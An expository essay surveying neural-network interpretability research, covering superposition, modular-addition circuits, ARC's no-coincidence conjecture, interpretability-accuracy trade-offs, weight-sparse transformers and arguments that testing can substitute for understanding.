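All of these experiments may be looking for readable features in the wrong place, because they examine single units. A feature can instead correspond to a direction in the representation, meaning a weighted combination of values across many units. In the example with wheels and grass, neither rotated unit has a clear meaning, but 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ still measures wheels exactly. A rotation leaves every such direction available, so Bau and colleagues' experiment shows only that readable features don't have to line up with single units.

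There may also be too many features for each to have its own unit. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, the features have overlapping directions. For example, two units can represent three features, A, B and C, like this:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the two units have the values 1 and 0. A feature is read by multiplying each unit's value by that feature's number for the unit, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. This correctly gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the units have the values 0.5 and 0.87, and the readings are about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. These are the right features, but their readings are too low. If all three are present, the unit values cancel to zero, so every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

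In this example, all three features affect the first unit, and two of them affect the second. Unlike with wheels and grass, no rotation can give each feature its own unit, because there are three features and only two units.

Many units in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one thing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 that were most active for each class of text. In a set of film reviews, the groups for the two classes overlapped by more than 60%, whereas two random groups of that size would share about 30% of their members. Crowding is one possible cause, but the paper cites evidence that a network's random starting weights can also produce polysemantic units, even when there is enough room for every feature.

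If crowding is part of the cause, adding units should help. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes toy models in which wider layers had fewer polysemantic units but required more computation. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that tripling the units in conv5 of an AlexNet variant produced many more unique detectors with almost the same accuracy, but increasing them further, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few.

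Researchers can also separate a unit's meanings after training. *DUNE* (2026) splits the polysemantic units of a trained image network into subunits that are easier to name, without reducing the network's accuracy. Earlier methods reduced it by up to seven percentage points. A unit may therefore be a sum of nameable parts even if nobody can name the unit itself. Most researchers who look for readable directions use sparse autoencoders, though researchers disagree about what the scores for sparse autoencoders measure.

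Leavitt and Morcos tested whether their penalty had only moved class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had lowered the maximum selectivity of these too, so not all of the selectivity had simply moved. But the best combinations were still more selective than the single units, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty barely changed the maximum.

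This check covers only classes, which are easy to penalise because the training data are labelled by class. To test whether a network can learn without any readable directions, researchers would have to stop all of them from forming. This would require penalising every feature a person might recognise, and nobody has a list of such features.

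## Does successful learning produce structure that people can understand?

Researchers cannot stop every readable feature from forming, but they can let a network learn freely and then try to work out what it does. If successful learning always produces structure that people can read, they should be able to find it every time. The case for expecting this has three premises:

1. A network that does well on new inputs has captured regularities in the task.
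2. Those regularities have a compact description.
3. People can learn to read compact descriptions.

Freiesleben describes a bolder argument, common in machine learning, that because people use concepts such as objects and grammatical rules, a network that does the same tasks must have developed the same concepts. He doubts this because a network can often succeed in other ways, such as by telling huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also cites evidence that networks learn textures that predict the right label but that people do not use, and concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. The three premises allow for non-human concepts, since people might learn to understand a regularity that they never use.

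### Addition on a circle

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 at 113. Transformers, the design behind most language models, have attention layers that mix information from different parts of the input. This one had a single attention layer followed by a layer of 512 ordinary units. It received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes between 4 and 6. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

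From the weights, Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 3, the network would start with the angles A = 300° and B = 90° and represent each by its cosine and sine:

cos A = 0.5, sin A = −0.87

cos B = 0, sin B = 1

Two trigonometric identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

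cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 + 0.87 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the angle for 1 o'clock. The network gives each possible answer, at angle C, a score of cos(A + B − C). The right answer, 1 o'clock, scores cos 0° = 1, and the opposite hour, 7 o'clock, scores cos 180° = −1.

The wrong answer 2 scores 0.87, nearly as high as the right answer. A second clock, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, helps by giving 2 a score of −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives a total of 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for anything else. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five such circles.

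A sum of five cosine terms, one for each circle, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores made the network worse, while removing everything else improved it, cutting the loss by 70%. The account was less complete for single units, because 79 of the 512 did not closely match a simple formula based on one circle.

### When the structure formed

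The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used the five circles to look for earlier changes. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only those circles, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the circles. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its test loss hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped in the next few thousand passes, as the network lost what it had memorised.

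The same network, trained on the same data, therefore had perfect training accuracy before and after the readable structure formed. This supports the first premise, because the network needed the structure for new pairs but not for pairs it had memorised.

The structure also depended on how the network was trained. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and solving the task with circles took smaller weights than memorising did. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, their networks never generalised.

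### Finding the right description

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent unreadability of networks that multiply modulo a prime number to researchers having arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. When they searched for circles in these networks, they found a mixture of every possible frequency, where a frequency is the number of times the numbers wrap around the circle. Multiplication therefore looked like a counterexample at first, because the networks seemed to use a different and less readable algorithm.

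Another order makes multiplication simple. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Multiplication modulo 7 can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which equals 5. This matches the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The numbers in a transformer that had learned to multiply modulo 113 fell into a few clean frequencies when arranged by exponent. The network was doing clock addition on the exponents.

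This is encouraging for the third premise, since people did learn to read the structure. But they already knew the number theory involved and exactly which function the network had to compute. Nobody has an equivalent theory for recognizing a kitchen in a photograph.

### Different algorithms for the same task

If each network finds its own way of doing a task, people may have to work out each one's method from scratch. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer that added modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same weight whatever they are. Both learned to place numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that only the first added angles. They called its method the Clock and the second network's method the Pizza.

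The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, half the 30° that stands for 1. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 1, such as 11 and 2 or 4 and 9, lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to.

This fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but near-opposites cause similar trouble. Combining several circles makes up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

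Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In the Pizza, but not in the Clock, the score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are. They measured this with a number that is close to 0 when distance matters a lot and close to 1 when it matters little. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. They also changed each input slightly and compared the effects on the output. The two inputs had almost identical effects in the constant-attention network, as expected for the Pizza, but not in the ordinary one.

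Either method would count as readable, so this finding alone doesn't refute the claim that learning produces readable structure. A less famous result in the same paper is a bigger problem for the claim. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles by the paper's strict test, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks add for future work.

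### Whether the algorithms really differ

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute the division into Clocks and Pizzas. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both are versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks do something similar but less exact. Each unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the groups from several circles overlap at the right answer.

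This bears on the second premise because it suggests how long the description has to be. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so making the modulus ten times larger adds a roughly fixed number of circles. The networks they trained fit this pattern. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the inputs are an exception, because they use every available frequency, and the number of frequencies is about half the modulus.

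In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They chose one circle in each network and recorded, for every pair of inputs, what all the units associated with it received from the previous layer. Plotted together, the values should form a circle if the network adds the angles, as a Clock does, and fill a disc if it averages the points, as a Pizza does. They filled a disc in both networks. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results, and the researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

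If they are right, part of Nanda and colleagues' account is wrong too. The numbers would still start on circles and the scores would still peak at the right answer, but the steps in between would differ. The two groups also measured different things. Networks can have the same shape in their first layer while their outputs depend on distance to different degrees, so whether two algorithms count as the same depends partly on how much detail the comparison includes. Specialists still disagreed in late 2025 about a middle step in such a tiny network, which is sobering for the third premise.

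### Convergence between networks

The universality hypothesis is that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The Platonic representation hypothesis, named by Huh and colleagues in 2024, is broader. It holds that representations become more alike as models improve, even between image models and language models, because the models learn about the same world. Researchers can test this by checking whether two models represent the same pairs of things as similar. For example, if an image model represents photographs of a beach and a harbour similarly, a language model should represent their captions similarly.

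If different networks converged on similar representations, new networks would be easier to read, because what people learned from one would help them with the next. Convergence would also suggest that the networks had captured something about the world and not just quirks of their training. But it is not evidence that people can read those representations. Rotating a representation, as Bau and colleagues did, leaves all distances between inputs unchanged, so a comparison based on distances would give readable units and unreadable mixtures of them the same score.

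### Two networks that draw the same skull

Even if a task has a compact description, a network may not use it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture, a skull with near left-right symmetry. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Because there are so few inputs, the values of any hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture.

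The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users had no set target. They saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more that looked interesting as parents, and the program changed the networks that generated those images to make new versions. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same design, starting from random weights, in the usual way to copy the skull.

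The two pictures look identical, but the units that produce them differ. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no layer is symmetrical until the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the skull separately, and entangled because parts that ought to be independent affect each other.

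Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The published examples are the best from each network, but Kumar and colleagues also released the full set.

Readable features might still have been hidden in combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by plotting the main directions of variation in each layer, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, and the bred network still changed in meaningful ways. A simple rotation is therefore unlikely to explain the trained network's apparent disorder, though it could still have a more complicated hidden order, as the multiplication case suggests.

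The skull shows that perfect performance doesn't guarantee readable structure. It is weaker evidence about generalising, because the trained network saw every pixel during training. Nanda and colleagues' network also lacked readable structure while it was only memorising. A fairer test would hide half the skull's pixels during training and examine only the networks that drew the hidden half correctly. The bred network also had an unusual history, since people chose its ancestors by eye and its design grew along with the picture.

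Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured in the same way. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three attempts, but answered 10 instead of 9 each time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it had no single procedure for addition. They admit that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fracture may remain even when the answers are right. That is possible, as the skull shows, but it means that correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only examining the model's internals could test it.

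### Whether every surprising regularity has a reason

A network may have an explanation even if people cannot read the network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, is interested in whether such explanations always exist. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", the principle that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would be sure there was a reason, even if they could not prove it.

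The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about logic circuits, which are fixed arrangements of simple operations on bits, not the circuits that researchers look for inside neural networks. These logic circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits and are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

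For n = 3, there are 64 inputs that end in three zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each would have about a 1 in 8 chance of giving an output that ends in three zeros, so about eight of them should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

(7/8)⁶⁴ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 5,000. In general the chance is about e to the power −2ⁿ, and for n = 10 it is already below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. Yet some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

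ARC conjectures that there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation, written as a string of symbols, and accepts or rejects the explanation. The program would accept some reasonably short string for every circuit with the property, but no string at all for 99% of random circuits. "Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the program's running time and the string's length grow no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size.

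The explanation does not have to be a proof, because the program may accept a few circuits that lack the property. This makes the conjecture much weaker than a version with 100% in place of 99%, which would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous open question in computer science.

### What would count against the conjecture

A trained network is surprising in a similar way, since its loss is far lower than that of a network with random weights. ARC wants to explain the low loss in full, and it believes it can because of the general idea behind the conjecture. ARC says that if the conjecture proved false, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

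To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that every fast checking program fails. Eric Neyman of ARC notes that this would not require a specific example of an unexplained circuit, only a proof that every such program misses some circuit that has the property. His colleague Jacob Hilton thinks ARC would also have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out to be common among random circuits, because it would then not be an outrageous coincidence.

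Support for the conjecture is harder to get. ARC expects that, even if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are probably too weak to prove it. Neyman reports that when small circuits in experiments had the property, the reason was obvious on inspection, but small circuits have little room for a less obvious one. The conjecture might also be true for an uninteresting reason. An earlier version concerned circuits that output 1 for every input, and a program could check those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation.

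The principle does not cover every pattern either. Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 patterns. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by chance, so we should not expect a reason for them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 and, by the time of publication, had not worked on it directly for a while. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, proves that with one extra assumption the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, but this does not show whether any of them is true. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, in 2025 ARC began pursuing a more practical goal, which is to learn more about a network's outputs from its structure than people can learn by running it on random inputs. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits this approach with producing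 many concrete technical problems and progress on them.

### Explanations too long for a person

Even if the conjecture is true and extends to neural networks, people might still be unable to understand those networks. ARC wants explanations that a computer can use, for example to detect when a model gives a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. It says people need not understand these explanations, because it considers it unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

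One obstacle to understanding a network is the length of its explanation. ARC suspects that the explanation of a logic circuit needs to be only slightly longer than the circuit itself. If so, a network with a billion weights could have an explanation of about a billion symbols. A person who read 1,000 symbols a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly six years just to read it. The explanation of the addition network takes only a few paragraphs because the same method, repeated on five circles, accounts for nearly everything the network does.

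A short explanation can be unreadable too. The conjecture requires only that the checking program accept the string, and ARC admits that the string might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural way.

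## Does requiring an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Researchers can require a learner to produce an interpretable model, instead of training a network without that constraint and trying to interpret it afterward. Whether this requirement reduces accuracy depends on what interpretable models can express and how much data the learner has.

### Restricting what a learner may choose

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) supposes that someone has judged each model a learner could choose as interpretable or not, which avoids having to define interpretability. The judgement may depend on the task and the audience, but not on the training data. The set of all the models is H, and the interpretable ones form a subset, H_I. The learner picks the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, either from all of H or only from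 H_I.

The chosen model's error on new data has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. The estimation error is the chosen model's additional error, which arises because the learner has limited data and may pick a model that fits the sample by luck. Moving from H to H_I cannot reduce the approximation error, but it may reduce the estimation error because a smaller set has fewer models that could fit by luck.

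Imagine a clinic that sorts patients into 100 equally common types, half of them over 60 and half younger. Within each type, 80% of patients have the same diagnosis, either ill or healthy, so no model can be wrong about fewer than 20% of patients. The readable models look only at whether a patient is over 60. The best one calls older patients ill and younger patients healthy, which is the usual diagnosis for 45 of the 50 types in each age group. It is wrong about 20% of patients in those 90 types and 80% in the other ten:

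0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

The unrestricted models can give each type its own diagnosis, so the best one has an error of 20%. But suppose the training data contain only one patient of each type. The learner can only copy that patient's diagnosis, which will be the unusual one for about a fifth of the types:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%

The learner restricted to readable models has 50 patients from which to choose a diagnosis for each age group, so it almost always finds its best rule. With more patients, the unrestricted learner catches up and then does better:

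| Training patients | Error with readable models | Error with unrestricted models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 per type) | 26% | 32% |
| 300 (3 per type) | 26% | 26.2% |
| 900 (9 per type) | 26% | 21.2% |
| no limit | 26% | 20% |

The amount of data needed depends on the set's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is 100 for the clinic's unrestricted models and 2 for its readable ones. With VC dimension V and m training examples, the estimation error is very likely to be at most roughly a constant times √(V/m). When m is far larger than V, the estimation error is small with or without the restriction, and only the approximation error matters. Dziugaite and colleagues use this to reconcile studies in which interpretable models were less accurate with studies in which they did just as well or better.

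The smaller set of models can lose its advantage even with a moderate amount of data. If the best unrestricted model makes almost no mistakes, the bound on estimation error for the unrestricted set can shrink like V/m instead of √(V/m). With V = 100 and m = 10,000 examples, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1. A set of readable models with V = 2, whose best model still makes many mistakes, would have a bound of √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. The unrestricted set would then have both the more accurate best model and the smaller bound on estimation error.

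A restriction can also make learning slower without making the best model any worse. Take formulas such as "(fever and cough) or (rash and headache) or (over 60 and smoker)", with three groups of conditions. Unless a widely doubted claim in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can always find a good formula of this form, even when the data fit one perfectly. But every such formula can be rewritten as a long list of requirements, like this:

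(fever or rash or over 60) and (fever or rash or smoker) and …

A fast algorithm can learn the long version, though it needs more data. For 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient, it has to consider (2 × 20)³ = 64,000 possible requirements. The two versions give the same answers, so in this case insisting on a short formula makes the problem hard.

### Simple models for structured data

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for many problems there is no trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, discusses her best-known example, COMPAS, a complex proprietary model used in the US justice system to predict whether defendants will be arrested again after release. Rudin proposed a list of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes, and reported that it was as accurate as COMPAS.

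This is a good reason not to use COMPAS, because a court can use three readable rules instead without losing accuracy. It is weaker evidence that readable models are as accurate as other models in general. COMPAS may not be the most accurate model possible, so a readable model that matches it might still be less accurate than the best one. Rudin's wider claim rests on many comparisons and concerns structured data, where each input, such as age, already means something to people.

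Rudin's later work with Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr offers a reason why simple models often do well. It concerns the Rashomon set of nearly optimal models:

Rashomon set = {models with error ≤ lowest error + tolerance}

If the set of nearly optimal models is large, they argue, it probably contains a simple one. Suppose one model in every 100 is nearly optimal, and 500 simple models are scattered among the rest as if at random. The chance that at least one of the 500 is nearly optimal is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If only one model in a million is nearly optimal, that chance drops to about 0.05%.

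Simple models are not really a random sample, though, as the clinic shows. It has 2¹⁰⁰ unrestricted models, because each of the 100 types can get either diagnosis. About 19 trillion of these, fewer than one in 10¹⁶, are within six percentage points of the best. A random handful of models would almost certainly miss them all, yet the readable rule about age is one of them, because age predicts illness in this clinic. A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a good simple model exists, but a problem with a simple pattern can have one even when the set is small. A large set might also contain no simple model if the task depends on many details at once.

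Noise makes the Rashomon set larger. In the clinic, choosing the wrong diagnosis for one type adds 0.6 points to the error. If only 60% of each type shared a diagnosis instead of 80%, the same mistake would add just 0.2 points, so a model could be wrong about 30 types instead of 10 and still be within six points of the best. Rearrest is also noisy because it depends partly on events after the prediction, which may help explain why three rules could match a complex model.

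The argument is weakest for images and language. A single pixel means almost nothing on its own, and another photograph of the same kitchen can have completely different pixel values. There may be an enormous number of nearly optimal image networks, but none of them will be simple if every simple rule about pixels is inaccurate. Rudin and her colleagues limit their claim to data with meaningful inputs, and Grote and Buchholz object that machine learning brings the largest benefits where the inputs are not meaningful.

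### How deep a decision tree must be

Another approach is to ask whether a small readable model could imitate an existing classifier. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study this for decision trees built from a fixed set of simple yes-or-no questions. They measure a tree's complexity by its depth, the largest number of questions it asks about any input. Its error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the classifier, so the error depends on which inputs are common.

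They prove that if the set of questions has a finite VC dimension, there are only three possibilities for any classifier:

- **Trees cannot imitate it.** For some data, the error stays above a certain level however deep the tree is.
- **Trees can imitate it, but with no limit on depth.** They can get as close as anyone likes, but no formula based on the desired error gives a depth that is enough for all data.
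- **Trees of a fixed depth can imitate it.** The same depth is enough for any desired error and any data.

Suppose the classifier reports whether a point lies inside a circle of radius 1. A decision tree that tests only a point's height can't separate a point inside the circle from one outside it at the same height. If the tree can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can divide the plane into regions that match the circle as closely as needed. But Bressan and colleagues expect the number of regions to grow without limit as the data points get closer to the circle's edge.

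A gap around the circle's edge solves this problem. Suppose no points lie between 1 and 1.1 units from the centre. An octagon drawn tightly around the circle has its corners about 1.08 units from the centre, so its boundary lies within the gap. A tree that tests whether a point is on the inner side of each of the octagon's eight lines then classifies every point correctly, wherever else the points lie.

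Surprisingly, there is nothing in between, such as a classifier whose depth must grow slowly as the desired error shrinks. The proof starts from trees that do only slightly better than guessing. If trees of some depth d can do this for all data, then a majority vote over some weighted mixture of them gives the right answer for every input in any finite sample. Because the VC dimension is finite, a fixed number r of trees can replace the mixture. A single tree can then apply all of their tests in turn and take a majority vote, so its depth is at most r × d. If no depth d is enough to beat guessing for all data, Bressan and colleagues show that for any proposed formula for the depth, they can construct data on which it fails.

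Without a finite VC dimension, the depth in the third case may grow as the desired error ε shrinks, but no faster than the logarithm of 1/ε. If trees of depth d have an error of at most ½ − γ for all data, the required depth is at most

(d / 2γ²) × log(1 / 2ε)

For trees of depth 3 that are right 60% of the time (γ = 0.1) and a desired error of 1%, the upper limit on depth is 150 × log 50, or several hundred questions. A much shallower tree might work. Still, both a bounded depth and a fixed depth may be more than people can manage.

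The theorem is about whether suitable trees exist, not how to find them, and each new dataset or desired error may need a different tree. A tree's simple questions also have to mean something to the reader. A question about which side of a line a point is on is easy to understand with two inputs, but with 784 pixels the answer depends on a weighted sum of them all, much like the output of a hidden unit in the digit network.

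### Language models with few connections

No known short decision tree can write computer programs, so for language models researchers restrict the network itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

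To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the circuit with the fewest connections that could do it with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted its training text about equally well.

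One circuit with only nine connections selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. One of its units detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's small size, because reading the circuit led them to a fault they had not known about.

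Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. On a fixed budget, choosing a sparse model therefore reduces accuracy, because the same money would buy a far more capable dense model. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient, since computer chips are much better at multiplying solid blocks of numbers than scattered ones.

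For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because the network has more ways to arrange its connections. The trade-off therefore becomes less severe with scale, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as a challenge.

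Small circuits may also make the models look more readable than they are. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits in models trained on simple stories. But the same search found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten. The search can therefore assemble a circuit for something the model never learned to do. Drori attributes this to the search rather than the sparse training, so the models may still be easier to read than dense ones.

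Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. They counted a rule as good if keeping the weight active only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it active only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

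By Gao and colleagues' strictest test, 9.6% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model had a rule that described them reliably, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design. Sparse training helps, but even in their best model the figure was only 15%.

Limiting how many units are active at once may reduce accuracy less than limiting how many connections they have. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small language models on children's stories. In their main model, only eight of the 8,192 units in each layer's main block can be active at a time. To score a unit, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted stories equally well and 50% for random guessing.

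The dense model needed only 1,024 units per layer to predict that well, so the readable model had to be larger to match it. But across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that going from 64 active units to eight requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance. It is uncertain whether this would hold for a large model, since theirs had five layers and learned from stories with a simple vocabulary.

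### Whether the cost depends on the definition

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict. By contrast, there is a proof that certain measures of fairness generally cannot all be satisfied at once. A similar proof for interpretability would be hard to write because interpretability, unlike accuracy, has no precise definition. Some philosophers conclude that it makes little sense to speak of a trade-off until someone defines interpretability.

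The loss in accuracy can depend on how interpretability is defined. Grote and Buchholz describe a type of deep network that compares parts of an image with typical examples it learned in training. It shows doctors which areas it used and how closely they matched the examples. In a test on breast scans, such a network came close to the best accuracy of the time. But it is interpretable only in that its reasoning resembles a doctor's. Nobody could work through its calculations by hand, and Grote and Buchholz admit that they are departing from the idea that an interpretable model must be simple. Requiring every unit to respond to a single class would reduce accuracy far more, judging by how badly Leavitt and Morcos's networks did when strongly pushed in that direction.

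In Dziugaite and colleagues' terms, each definition of interpretability picks out its own set H_I. A looser definition adds models to the set, so the set's approximation error can only fall or stay the same. If every model counts as interpretable, the requirement excludes nothing and can't reduce accuracy. The philosophical reply therefore works against the general claim that requiring interpretability reduces accuracy, but not against a specific claim, such as that no list of ten rules about pixels can match the best image classifier. That claim doesn't depend on how interpretability is defined.

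Grote and Buchholz also argue that there is no real trade-off when one goal clearly matters more. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers can treat its predictions as hypotheses and check them by experiment, so they should choose the most accurate model even if they can't read it. This is sensible advice for choosing a model, but it leaves open the possibility that a readable version might be less accurate.

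## Can testing replace understanding?

Researchers can check AlphaFold's predictions by experiment, so they have little need to know how it makes them. Some philosophers think much the same is true of any system that people can test properly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are justified in relying on a system that has a good record at the job they want it to do.
2. Tests can establish that record without anyone knowing how the system works.
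3. Once tests have established the record, understanding the system gives people no further reason to rely on it.

If all of this is right, people do not need to understand a system before they rely on it.

### The argument in medicine and philosophy

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) credits the philosopher Alex John London with first making this argument for machine learning in medicine, in 2019. London points out that medicine, like machine learning, often produces powerful tools before anyone knows why they work. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, without being sure how it works. He wants hospitals to judge a model as they would a drug, preferably by a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. It would be a double standard to require an explanation of how the model works but not of how the drug works.

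Doctors also have reason to distrust explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible and easy to understand, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a more general position called computational reliabilism. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to calculate chemotherapy doses. They say that its staff are justified in believing the results, even if nobody can follow the calculation, as long as the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the system's outputs with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that the results are not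 an artefact of the model's design, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

Grote objects that this standard is too low. The formal definition only requires a reliable system to be more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that succeeds by luck. A dosing system that is right 60% of the time would pass if the alternative were right 50% of the time, though no hospital should use either. Durán and Jongsma would need to say how accurate and robust a medical system must be.

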